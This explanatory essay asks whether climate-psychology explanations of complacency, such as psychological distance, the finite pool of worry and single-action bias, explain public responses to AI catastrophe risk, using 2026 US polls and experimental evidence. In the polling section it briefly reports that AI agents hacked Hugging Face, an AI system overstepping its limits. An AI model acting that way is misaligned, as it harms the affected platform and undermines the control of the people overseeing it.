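# Psychological Distance and the Finite Pool of Worry: Do Explanations of Climate Complacency Apply to AI Risk?

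## What climate psychologists set out to explain

The psychology of climate change is the study of how people perceive a warming planet, how much it worries them and what they do about it. Since the 2000s, researchers have repeatedly asked why the public and most governments have responded so weakly to a danger that climate scientists consider grave. Their best-known answers are that the danger feels far away, that people think about faraway things in vague terms, that nobody can worry about everything at once, and that taking one small helpful action reduces people's worry.

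It is unclear whether these explanations of climate complacency, though a natural place to start, also explain why people dismiss warnings that artificial intelligence (AI) could escape human control or kill enormous numbers of people. Psychologists applied them to climate change, a slow, well-measured problem on which scientists broadly agree, and some have fared poorly in tests even there.

### The climate puzzle

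In *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006), Elke Weber, a psychologist then at Columbia University, tried to explain why citizens and officials, with a few exceptions, were less concerned about global warming than climate scientists were. She thought this mattered because worry moves people to protect themselves. People learn to worry mostly by living through bad outcomes, and few Americans had yet lived through one that they could attribute to warming. Statistics about the future provoke less worry, so most people were not alarmed.

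*The Psychology of Climate Change Communication* (Shome and Marx, 2009), a guide from Columbia's Center for Research on Environmental Decisions (CRED), where Weber also worked, reported that most US residents considered climate change a serious problem. Many could name a few things they might do about it, but they weren't doing them. Nor did they consider it a high national priority. In a 2008 Pew Research Center poll, it ranked well below the economic downturn and health care reform, and it had since slipped to the bottom of the list. Several years later, the usual problems still led, with 80 percent of Americans calling strengthening the economy a top priority, 74 percent jobs and 73 percent defence against terrorism (WJCT, *How Psychology Can Save the World From Climate Change*, 2015).

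Shome and Marx also drew on a national survey from July 2007, in which 52 percent of respondents agreed that climate change was a "very serious threat" to plants and animals, 40 percent to people in other countries, 30 percent to people elsewhere in the United States, 19 percent to themselves and their families, and 18 percent to their own community. Many later arguments rely on results like these. Shome and Marx took the pattern as a sign that Americans wrongly saw the problem as somebody else's. But some of it may reflect accurate judgment, because an American in 2007 was less exposed than a farmer in a poor, hot country. The survey can't show how much of the pattern was error.

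Climate psychologists set out to explain at least two puzzles. Weber describes a public that does not worry enough, while Shome and Marx describe one that thinks the problem is serious but does little about it. The Association for Psychological Science, in a cover story on CRED's work, described something in between, in which most Americans did not think they personally needed to worry, even if they accepted that warming was under way. An explanation of why people fail to worry does little to explain why people who do worry fail to act.

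### Four explanations

Psychological distance is how far something feels from oneself. *Climate Change From a Distance* (Wang, Hurlstone and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to Kurt Lewin, whose field theory explained behaviour by the distances and forces people perceive between themselves and the things around them. Its modern form comes from the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman. In *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (2010), they proposed that people measure distance from the self, here and now, in four dimensions: time, space, social relation and hypotheticality, which is how unreal or improbable an event seems. Climate change can seem distant in all four, because its worst effects lie decades away, in other countries and among strangers, and nobody can say exactly how bad they will be. In *Improving Public Engagement With Climate Change* (2015), van der Linden,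 Maibach and Leiserowitz linked distance in time, space and social relation to the public's habit of putting off decisions about emissions and adaptation.

Construal level is how abstractly or concretely a person thinks about something. People often confuse it with distance, which is a separate idea. Trope and Liberman's *Temporal Construal* first developed the theory for time alone, proposing that people picture a distant event by a few general features that seem essential and a near one by its incidental details. For example, people think of their long-term health in terms of "exercising regularly" but of their health tomorrow in terms of a run before work. Weber used this idea to explain inaction on climate change. Coastal flooding in 30 or 50 years is too abstract to have the concrete associations that stir emotion, while a hurricane due tomorrow has plenty of them. The sacrifices needed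 to cut emissions are also concrete, because they fall on people now, so they outweigh the vague benefits. This last step is not clearly part of the original theory. Keller, Marsh and colleagues (2022), in *A systematic review of the psychological distance of climate change*, note that the theory concerns which information people use in deciding, and doesn't necessarily imply that a nearer problem gets more action.

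The finite pool of worry is the hypothesis that people's capacity for worry is limited, so that more worry about one threat means less about others. Weber credited it to Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer, whose 1991 research made a slightly different claim, that people have a limited stock of emotional resources, which recovers with time, and therefore prefer bad events to be spread out. Weber's example was that Americans seemed to grow more afraid of terrorism and less concerned about the environment and civil liberties after the attacks of September 11, 2001. If the hypothesis is right, a recession can reduce concern about warming, but a successful climate campaign could also reduce concern about some other danger that deserves attention.

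Weber herself coined the term "single-action bias" for the tendency to stop after one protective action because it has relieved the worry. The idea came from her work on farmers, reported in Weber (1998), *Perception and expectation of climate change*. Farmers who were concerned about global warming in the early 1990s were likely to change how they farmed (for instance by irrigating), protect their prices through the futures market, or lobby the government (for example on ethanol taxes). Hardly any did more than one of these, though a mixture might have served them better. Weber compared this to a flag that goes up when a person senses danger and comes down after any single response, whether or not it was the best one available. She suggested that the habit did little harm in an ancestral world where one action usually dealt with the danger.

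All four ideas reached people who write about climate for a living, partly because some of the researchers also wrote the advice. Weber closed her 2006 paper by recommending that communicators make future events concrete and move them closer in time and space, but warned that this could have side effects on people's other worries. Shome and Marx turned this into instructions. They advised communicators to tell New Yorkers what rising seas will do to their subway rather than to Bangladesh, and to talk about effects that have already begun. They also advised them to decide which risks the public ought to keep in mind and to acknowledge that the audience has other troubles.

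To demonstrate single-action bias, they proposed asking an audience who has switched to efficient light bulbs, then who turns the computer off at night, then who does both, and watching the hands go down. This is a good way to start a conversation but very weak evidence, because the number of people who do both can't exceed the number who do either one, and will nearly always be smaller, whether or not the bias exists.

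Weber also worked with Swim, Clayton and colleagues on *Psychology and Global Climate Change* (2009), a task-force report for the American Psychological Association, and CRED published a successor guide, *Connecting on Climate* (2014), with the nonprofit ecoAmerica. Writers further from the original research dropped its hedges. Iben Holstener Hjorth, for example, writes in advice on the website of the Green Climate Fund's evaluation unit that people "have a finite pool of worry". The evidence for both ideas is weaker. In its review of earlier work, *Psychological distance and pro-environmental behavior*, a study of hikers affected by wildfire, found little sign that reducing distance works on its own, and the review *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* judged the support for a finite pool of worry to be mixed.

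### Concern, attention, priority and action

Much of the trouble in this literature comes from letting one word, usually "concern" or "engagement", cover several things. Four need separating.

Concern is how worried people say they are about a threat. Priority is how high they rank it against other problems. Attention is how much they think about it from day to day. Action is what they do about it, in their own lives and by pressuring companies and governments.

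Ruth, an invented bookkeeper for a plumbing firm in Ohio, sincerely tells a pollster that she is very worried about climate change. Asked to rank a dozen national problems, she puts it ninth, after prices, health care, crime and some others. In the month before the call, she thought about it twice, both times because it was on the news. She has bought efficient light bulbs, but she has never written to her congressman about emissions or let the issue decide her vote. Her concern is high, but she gives climate change low priority and even less attention, and she has done little about it.

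These answers are consistent with each other, and any one of them can change without the others. If Ruth lost her job, climate change would probably drop to eleventh, though she would be no less worried about it. If a flood hit the next county, she might think about the climate every day for two weeks but give the pollster the same answer as before. If the state paid for heat pumps, she might install one to save money, and her emissions would fall without any change in her opinions.

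Shome and Marx illustrate the finite pool of worry with polls from 2008 and 2009, when the economy rose to the top of Americans' lists of priorities and the environment fell. But when one issue rises in a ranking, another has to fall, even if people are just as worried about warming as they were the year before. Polls of that kind show a change in priorities, not necessarily in worry. They fit equally well with a finite pool of attention, the related idea that threats compete for people's thoughts rather than their fears.

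The explanations also address different questions. Distance and abstraction are mainly meant to explain low concern, so they explain little about Ruth, who is already very worried. Single-action bias is meant to explain why people stop acting, and it presupposes that they were worried to begin with, since changing a light bulb can't relieve a worry they never had.

### From warming to AI

AI catastrophe here means harm from AI on the scale of human extinction, permanent loss of human control, or mass death. It does not include smaller harms that AI already causes or may soon cause, such as scams or lost jobs. The two are easy to confuse in practice. If the pollster calls Ruth back and she says she is very worried about AI, she may be thinking of her bookkeeping job.

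One difference between AI risk and climate risk that bears directly on the psychology is the time span of the forecasts. People who expect an AI catastrophe tend to talk in years or a few decades, while climate projections commonly run to the middle or end of the century. The AI estimates depend on timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability.

Experts also agree much less about AI risk than about climate change. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses the science, judged it at least 90 percent likely that greenhouse gases from human activity had caused most of the warming since the mid-twentieth century. No body of similar standing has made a comparable statement about AI catastrophe, and AI researchers' estimates of its probability range from almost zero to more than 50 percent. The comparison is a little unfair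 to AI researchers, because the climate panel was explaining warming that had already happened and they are guessing at an event with no precedent, but the public still hears them disagree.

These differences should have opposite effects, with shorter forecasts making AI catastrophe feel nearer in time and open disagreement making it feel less real. Wang, Hurlstone and colleagues point out in *Construal Level Theory and Psychological Distancing* that things people imagine in the far future also tend to feel more uncertain. But on many accounts, AI catastrophe will come soon if it comes at all. Advice on communicating climate change, which mostly tries to make effects feel closer in time and space, may therefore address the wrong kind of distance for AI.

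So carrying an explanation over from warming to AI takes more than a resemblance. There are three questions to ask of each one.

Low concern about a risk, ranking it low, or failing to act on it is complacency only if it is a mistake given what the person could reasonably know and do. Climate psychologists could mostly take the mistake for granted because they could compare public views with a scientific consensus, and Weber's argument starts from the gap between the two. Experts have no settled view of AI risk, so a person who rates it low may be agreeing with a respectable minority of specialists, or may have worked out that nothing she does will change it. Complacency also requires that people are in fact unconcerned, which for AI has to be established by polls rather than theory.

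Psychological distance is a well-known and intuitive explanation of climate complacency, but it may still fail when tested. If making climate change feel closer does not lead people to act, there is not much reason to expect a better result from making AI catastrophe feel closer. A correlation between feeling close to climate change and supporting climate policy would also be weaker evidence for the explanation than it looks, because some people might say the danger is far away because they doubt the science.

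Each mechanism can explain complacency about AI only if its triggering conditions hold there. Psychological distance requires a threat that feels remote, and a finite pool of worry requires a rival threat that people are worried about at the same time. Single-action bias requires a first action that is easy, available to ordinary people and satisfying enough to reduce their worry. Climate change offers many such actions, such as switching light bulbs, recycling, or taking a train instead of a flight. They are harder to name for AI catastrophe. Signing an open letter or cancelling a chatbot subscription might qualify, but single-action bias cannot explain the inaction of people who never found a first action to take.

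## How worried people are about AI, and how high they rank it

Explaining why people are complacent about AI catastrophe first requires checking that they are. By September 2026, most American adults were telling pollsters they feared AI could threaten humanity, but hardly any named it as the country's main problem.

### What Americans told pollsters in September 2026

Several pollsters asked about AI within a few weeks of one another. Shortly before, OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for slower development. The polls may therefore have measured worry near a peak.

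Public First, a London polling firm, surveyed 2,064 adults online for *Politico* from September 13 to 15. According to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, including 17 percent who thought it "almost certain" and 20 percent who called the risk "significant." CBS News's *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported on September 18 that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

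The highest figure came on September 30 from a national Quinnipiac University poll of adults, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It found 38 percent very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, while 25 percent were not so concerned or not concerned at all. Asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents. So some of those who fear for human survival may be thinking of people misusing AI rather than AI acting on its own.

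AP-NORC, a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28. Of these, 64 percent said that AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten thought it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Neither result measures worry directly, since people who want AI slowed or controlled don't necessarily expect it to cause harm.

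### How the wording changes the answer

These numbers don't measure how many Americans expect an AI catastrophe, partly because people can mean different things by "concerned". Suppose Ruth, the bookkeeper, puts the chance of human extinction from AI at one in ten thousand. She could honestly tell a pollster that she is very concerned, because extinction would be so terrible, or that she is not concerned, because she doesn't expect it. This is probably why more people say they are concerned about a catastrophe than say one is likely. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) reported in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that around 60 percent of the public in various polls were concerned about losing control of AI, even though both the public and experts tended to consider catastrophic risks unlikely.

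*Politico*'s pollsters asked about the size of the risk, which avoids some of this ambiguity, but "moderate" is a broad category. Without the people who chose it, the total falls from 63 to 37 percent. Quinnipiac's total falls from 73 to 38 percent without the "somewhat concerned". The similarity may be a coincidence, but a little over a third seems a fairer estimate of how many Americans are seriously worried.

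Naming AI may also affect how people answer. Around March 2026, 41 percent of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race, according to YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*. Anyone who fears that AI will do this must also fear that a technology will, so the figure should be at least as high as the one for AI. Yet it is far below Quinnipiac's 73 percent. Six months of news could explain some of the gap, and so could the wording, because it is easier to believe that something could threaten human survival than that it will end the human race. YouGov's respondents were also much less likely to take a side, as about 14 percent gave neither answer, compared with 2 percent of Quinnipiac's.

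Some pollsters ask people to choose from a list. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 adults to pick up to three dangers that they thought most likely to cause human extinction. Fifty-five percent picked nuclear war, 34 percent climate change and 26 percent a pandemic. This format doesn't record worry about AI among people who consider it the fourth most likely cause, and it lets people pick three causes even if they think extinction is very unlikely.

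The time limit in a question matters too. *Politico* asked about AI eventually destroying humanity, so a person who expects that to take 300 years could still call it almost certain. The research group Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 American adults in April 2023 and asked about extinction within 10 years and within 50, which makes the answers easier to interpret.

Questions that ask people whether they agree with a statement tend to produce very high numbers. In June 2026, 84 percent of the 1,007 likely voters surveyed online for the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should ensure that someone addresses it. The statement combined two claims, so respondents could not accept one and reject the other. People also tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them. When the institute asked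 about federal oversight of AI in eight different ways, support ranged from 59 to 78 percent.

### Who became more worried

Because wording affects answers so much, only a repeated question can show a trend, and Our World in Data has pointed out that comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI are rare. One of the longer series, from Pew Research Center (2026), tracks the share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about AI. That share rose from 38 percent in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, to 52 percent the following summer. It then hardly changed for three years, at 51 percent in 2024, 50 percent in 2025 and 52 percent in June 2026.

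Pessimism about AI's effect on everyday life did not follow the same trend as fears for humanity. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported a March Quinnipiac poll in which 55 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points in a year. The figure was 53 percent in September, so a summer of alarming news had no visible effect on it.

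The best comparison for catastrophe itself is YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Between 2023 and September 2026, the share of liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42 to 61 percent, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 percent.

The messengers may explain some of this. Engagious (2026), which tests political messages, tried the argument that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found the argument fairly convincing and conservatives did not. President Trump has dismissed such warnings. Which party is in power may also matter. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), 56 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans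 were confident in late 2024, under a Democratic president, that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, 44 percent of Democrats and 56 percent of Republicans were confident, while overall confidence had barely changed.

The political split appears modest. In the *Politico* poll, 60 percent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 70 percent of Kamala Harris voters. A study by Clearer Thinking found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern about AI, although that measure covered 16 worries, including discrimination and the suffering of AI systems.

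### Where AI ranks among other problems

People worry about AI much more than they prioritize it. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to communicate the risks of AI, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at the foundation, report that respondents ranked AI below problems including war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

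A year later AI had risen little, if at all, in Americans' unprompted answers. Every month the polling company Gallup asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and lets people answer in their own words. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem* table (2026), answers about AI would most naturally fall under the advance of computers and technology, a category that never got more than 1 percent from March to September 2026. In September 30 percent of people named the government or poor leadership, 13 percent inflation and 10 percent immigration.

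In the same month, 17 percent of Americans told *Politico*'s pollsters that AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, and about 1 percent told Gallup that technology was the country's biggest problem. The gap may be partly because some of the 17 percent were expressing a general dislike of AI, or clicking without much thought, as people sometimes do in online surveys. Gallup's wording also makes people less likely to name a future, global danger, because it is about "this country" and "today". A person who thinks AI will kill everyone in 2060 can consistently say that today's biggest problem is the price of groceries. Someone afraid of losing a job to AI might say "unemployment". Gallup also dates its September survey from the first of the month, so it may have missed part of the reaction to that month's warnings.

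In principle, polls before the November midterm elections give AI a better chance of being rated highly, because people can rate every issue as important. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, found the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran at the top of Gallup's list. In an AP-NORC survey, the economy and living costs came well ahead of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). However, 74 percent of the AI Policy Institute's respondents thought AI would become a more important political issue.

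Climate change also ranks low. Only about 1 percent of Gallup's respondents named the environment, pollution or climate change in any of those months, despite decades of news coverage and far stronger agreement among scientists than about AI risk.

### What people do about it

Large majorities back regulation when asked. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 percent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and *Politico*'s respondents preferred a pause to continued development by 48 to 31 percent. But people give up nothing by saying yes to a pollster. Engagious also found that people supported six AI policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks, so their support is weak evidence of worry.

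There is little evidence of anything more demanding. Trippenbach and colleagues examined online searches, a rough measure of attention. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released its much-publicised 2023 statement on extinction risk. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. The researchers concluded that three years of prominent warnings had not produced mass mobilisation. When they tested messages on 1,063 people, those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group, and those about risks to jobs and children showed the most potential to move people to act.

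That was before the events of 2026. There has been some activity since, but not obviously a movement. When the New York City Council held a hearing on AI safety on October 5, an Associated Press photographer photographed a small group holding signs outside City Hall, though one photograph of one hearing is weak evidence.

People have resisted data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs, with more energy. Ortutay and Sanders noted that these had become prominent in major midterm races, and in a poll cited by EconoTimes 72 percent opposed an AI data centre in their community. Many of them may be thinking of noise and electricity bills. The AI Policy Institute's survey suggests that AI itself is part of it, though. Fifty-seven percent preferred a ban on local data centres to allowing them with no AI rules, but only 38 percent still preferred the ban when the alternative came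 with safety requirements and job protections. (Some people may simply like a compromise when a pollster offers one.)

Voting on the issue of AI is difficult in any case. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither party to do a good job. Even a very worried voter has little reason to base her vote on AI if she sees no difference between the parties on it.

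### Worry without priority or action

In the autumn of 2026, most Americans treated AI the way Ruth treats climate change. They were worried about it but ranked it low and did little. They were much closer to the public Shome and Marx described than to the one Weber described, which didn't worry enough.

Explanations of low concern are still relevant to AI. A quarter of Quinnipiac's respondents were not worried, conservatives are no more worried than in 2023, and about half of the 73 percent who were concerned were only "somewhat" concerned. If people must be very worried before they change what they do, a lack of strong worry may explain some of the inaction. Concern could also fall again when news coverage of AI declines.

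Most Americans have said they are concerned about AI causing human extinction, so it has become hard to argue that AI catastrophe is too strange or too frightening for ordinary people to worry about. Less than a year earlier, in 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues came close to arguing this. They suggested that much of the population may be incapable of engaging with warnings of extinction because people avoid thoughts of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle with dangers outside their experience. But their main aim was to explain why nobody had mobilised, and they may well be right about that.

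Psychological distance is compatible with the rise in concern if the year's events made AI catastrophe feel closer. The difference between liberals and conservatives is harder for it to explain, because both groups live in the same country and heard about the same hacks. A limitation that all human minds share can't by itself explain why concern rose by 19 points in one group and stayed flat in the other. Single-action bias is more plausible now that concern has risen, because it applies only to people who are already worried.

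## Whether distance causes inaction

According to the usual account, climate change feels far away, so it stirs less emotion, so people do less about it. The standard advice to communicators is to make the danger feel closer, which psychologists call proximising. This is good advice only if each step of the account is true.

Researchers can test each part of this account separately. If distance explains why the public as a whole does so little about climate change, most people must think of it as far away. If distance explains why some people do less than others, those who feel furthest from climate change should worry least and do least. And if distance causes inaction, rather than just accompanying it, people who come to feel closer should then worry more and do more. Campaigners who use proximising rely on this last prediction, because they try to increase action by making people feel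 closer.

### Where people place climate change

In *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated*, van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023) reviewed 27 opinion polls from around the world, including China, the United States, Britain, Australia and the European Union, and found that most people thought climate change was happening now and nearby. In 12 of the polls, a consistent majority believed that it was already occurring, according to a digest by the British Psychological Society. Almost half of Americans polled thought so as early as 1997, according to Ben Newell, a psychologist at the University of New South Wales, in the university's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'*.

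This is compatible with the 2007 survey that Shome and Marx relied on, even though only 18 percent of Americans in that survey saw a very serious threat to their own community. Ruth may be quite sure that Ohio is getting warmer and still think that the worst of it will happen in Bangladesh. The polls are strong evidence against the idea that people think climate change isn't happening yet, or isn't happening here, but weaker evidence against the idea that people expect others to suffer most from it.

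Van Valkengoed and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether people who see climate change as more distant do less about it. In some studies, people who thought it would affect faraway places were more willing to support action. This isn't very surprising, since people also give to famine relief without expecting a famine at home. The reviewers also examined 30 experimental studies and found little evidence that changing how distant climate change felt made people do more. For example, people who watched videos about local effects had much the same intentions as people who watched videos about effects elsewhere.

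If the reviewers are right, constantly saying that the public finds climate change remote could do some harm. Newell worries that people who hear this will overestimate how indifferent everyone else is and see less reason to act themselves. Van Valkengoed told Grist, a climate news site, that something similar might be one reason Americans underestimate how popular climate policies are.

### Forty surveys and thirty-four experiments

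Langlais, Mauduy and colleagues (2026, *Does psychological distance to climate change affect climate action?*) estimated the size of the effects by combining earlier results in two meta-analyses, one of correlational studies and one of experiments.

In the 40 correlational studies, researchers measured how distant climate change felt to people and how much they did, or meant to do, about it. Across 82 estimates from 36,305 people, those who felt climate change was more distant tended to do less about it, or to intend to do less, with an average correlation of −.24. In the 34 experimental studies, researchers tried to make climate change feel closer to some participants and compared them with the rest. Across 84 estimates from 57,855 people, the average effect on action was .03.

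Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation between people that it accounts for. How distant climate change feels therefore accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in climate action, and whether somebody received a distance-reducing message accounts for about 0.1 percent. If two people are picked at random, the one who feels closer to climate change will be more active roughly 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. If one person received a distance-reducing message and the other didn't, the one who received it will be more active roughly 52 percent of the time.

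Missing studies don't seem to have distorted either figure. Researchers sometimes leave disappointing results unpublished, which makes the published average too high, but Langlais and colleagues checked for this and their conclusions held.

The studies varied widely, especially the correlational ones, so the averages may hide some messages that worked and others that backfired. In the correlational studies, distance was more closely related to mitigation (efforts to limit warming) than to adaptation (efforts to cope with it). In the experiments, messages that targeted several kinds of distance at once did better than messages that targeted only one. In other planned tests, the team found that the variation was not explained by participants' vulnerability to climate change, the year, a study's risk of bias or whether it had been published. An exploratory analysis found that messages could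 have effects above .10 on personal intentions under the best conditions. An effect of .10 would still account for only about 1 percent of the variation in intentions, which are easier to change than behaviour.

Some experiments support the usual account that distance causes inaction. *Distance to climate change consequences reduces willingness to engage in low-cost mitigation* reports a German online experiment in which distance made people less willing to take low-cost actions against climate change. But it also notes that surveys consistently link distance to inaction, while experimental results are much less consistent.

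### How doubt could produce the correlation

Carl, who owns the plumbing firm where Ruth keeps the books, thinks climate scientists exaggerate. He sees the effects of climate change as uncertain, decades off and mostly other people's problem, and he opposes a carbon tax. A researcher who surveyed a thousand people like Ruth and Carl would find that those who see climate change as distant are less likely to support action. But Carl's doubt produced both his sense of distance and his opposition to the tax, and he would probably see a film about flooding in Ohio as more exaggeration.

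Surveys can make this worse by treating doubt as distance. One statement that researchers have used to measure hypothetical distance is "I am uncertain what the effects of climate change will be in 2050." Carl would agree with it, and so would quite a few climate scientists. Langlais and colleagues found that the strength of the correlation depended on which scale researchers used and which kinds of distance it covered. One would expect this if some scales partly measured doubt, although there could be other reasons.

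Acting on climate change may also make it feel closer. Suppose a friend persuades Ruth to join a local environmental group. She will hear a lot there about how warming is affecting the county, and a year later she may tell a pollster that climate change feels very close.

### Whether the messages were too weak

The experiments may have failed because the messages didn't make climate change feel much closer. If so, they don't show what would happen if it did.

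An average effect of .03 means that people who received the messages took about 0.06 standard deviations more action than people who didn't. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread.) Suppose the correlation of −.24 is entirely causal, so that moving someone one standard deviation closer to climate change raises action by 0.24 standard deviations. Messages that moved people a quarter of a standard deviation closer would then raise action by 0.06, which is what the experiments found. So the gap between .24 and .03 is compatible with distance being a real cause of inaction and the typical message reducing distance only slightly.

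Many of the messages were probably weak. Langlais, Mauduy and colleagues (2024), in *Going the distance?*, observed that experimenters often fail to reduce the perceived distance of climate change by much. Seger, Burkardt and colleagues (2026), in *Whose house is on fire; when will we fail?*, tried to make climate change feel socially closer and nearer in time, and got inconsistent results. This helps the theory but makes its advice hard to follow, because charities will struggle to make climate change feel closer if trained psychologists do.

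In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) tested letters written by AI, which were supposed to have a stronger effect. They had American parents read about two possible futures in 2050, one in which society had acted on climate change and one in which it hadn't. They randomly assigned each parent to read a factual report, a letter from an invented person living in 2050, or a letter that seemed to come from the parent's own child, which the AI had tailored using the child's name, age, gender and location. The researchers then asked the parents about climate policy and let them donate a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity.

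Among the 1,654 parents who read about both futures, the letters raised empathy with people living in 2050 by more than half a point. They had no detectable effect on support for climate policy or on donations, and the child's letter did no better than the stranger's. The letters also barely changed the two kinds of distance the researchers measured, so the experiment is a poor test of whether distance matters. It is a better test of proximising as a strategy, because a message can hardly come from anyone closer than one's own child.

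The results for empathy show that a correlation can be a poor guide to an intervention's effect. Among these parents, each extra point of empathy was associated with about half a point more support for climate policy on a seven-point scale. If empathy had caused the support, the letters should have raised support by about 0.3 points, but the estimated changes were −0.01 and −0.05. Empathy may not cause support, or the letters may have had another effect that offset the gain from empathy. Parents who read the letters rated the good future as less likely than parents who read the report did, and people who thought the good future less likely supported climate policy less.

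### When closeness rises and attitudes don't

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is a better test of the theory, because the program it describes does make things feel closer. The program helps a person write a story about a future event as if it had happened to them. It drafts an opening based on the person's answers to some questions about their life. As the person types, it suggests short continuations that they can accept or ignore.

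In an experiment on science funding with 1,007 American adults, one group spent about six minutes using a program to write about waiting 14 months to see a specialist because the government had cut grants that train doctors. A second group read a story about a girl whose cancer was cured by an experimental therapy. A third group used the same program to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity. A later experiment with 894 people was about satellite security instead, and the writers imagined a cyberattack that disrupted their daily lives.

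| Topic | Compared with | Rise in closeness | Rise in policy support | Rise in support that closeness would predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | Reading a story | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Science funding | Irrelevant writing | 0.80 | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.33 |
| Satellite security | Reading a story | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Satellite security | Irrelevant writing | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.54 |

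All figures are in standard deviations. The last column comes from the team's analysis of how strongly closeness and support were correlated among participants. Closeness rose by a large and nearly equal amount in both experiments. A rise of 0.90 means that the average participant in the treatment group felt closer to the issue than about four fifths of the control group, who had written about something irrelevant.

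Policy support rose clearly only for satellites. People who wrote about science funding felt much closer to the issue than those who wrote about celebrities, but they were hardly any keener to fund science. The messages weren't too weak to make people feel closer, so either closeness matters less than the correlation suggests, or something else in the stories pushed people the other way. For satellites, support rose by more than closeness would predict, so the stories must have changed minds in other ways too. People may simply have learned something, since several wrote afterwards that they hadn't realised how much they relied on satellites, for example to pay by card.

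Ashkinaze and colleagues think the difference comes from how settled people's opinions already were. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security over the previous two years, and political ideology explained about six times as much of the variation in opinions about science funding. People who said they knew little about science funding became more supportive after writing, while those who said they knew more hardly changed. The explanation is plausible, but the team didn't test it directly. They also used different questions to measure support in the two experiments, and asked them immediately after the writing, so the experiments don't show whether the effects lasted even a week.

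The stories also caused problems. About one in eight of the people who criticised the science-funding exercise said they had focused on their own predicament and lost sight of the policy. In the satellite experiment, the most common criticism was that the story was implausible, and one participant called it "a bit too doomsday to be believable." A story about human extinction might draw the same criticism.

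### Attitudes and effort

Researchers have to ask people for time or effort to find out whether closeness makes them do anything harder than support a policy in a survey.

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 techniques on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Reducing psychological distance strengthened belief in climate change more than any other technique, but only by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. Participants could then get real trees planted by doing a tedious task, searching pages of numbers. None of the techniques made people do more of this task, and reducing distance appeared to make them do less.

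People also differ over how to read these results. *Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging* presents the gains in belief as evidence that proximising remains promising. The apparent drop in tree planting suggests otherwise, but the techniques that seemed to cause it were also the slowest, so participants may simply have run out of patience.

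An experiment within the same collaboration avoided this problem. In *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation*, Cutler, Contreras-Huerta and colleagues (2025) gave 3,055 people in six countries a series of choices between resting for a small donation to charity and rapidly clicking boxes for a larger one. Resting took as long as clicking, so nobody could save time by refusing. In half of the rounds the money went to a charity that cuts carbon emissions, and in the other half to one that feeds the hungry. People who had seen none of the climate material worked harder for the food charity than for the climate charity. According to *Boosting climate motivation with psychological interventions*, the distance-reducing material showed people that climate change was already affecting them and their communities. This material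 made them more willing to work for the climate charity relative to the food charity, as did material that presented climate action as patriotic.

This is the best evidence that proximising can change what people do, and it fits the idea that impatience explains the fall in tree planting. But clicking boxes for ten seconds is very different from writing to a congressman. The team also excluded nearly half of the eligible participants for misunderstanding the instructions or missing too many rounds, so the result may hold only for people who pay close attention.

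Making climate change feel closer may also need to be combined with other measures to change behaviour. *The Psychological Distance and Climate Change* describes an experiment by Soliman and colleagues in which making the consequences feel imminent and telling people about social norms led them to behave more sustainably only when done together. Langlais and colleagues likewise recommend combining proximising with methods that help people act on their intentions. Newell would rather focus on making climate-friendly choices cheaper and easier, and on convincing people that what they do will make a difference.

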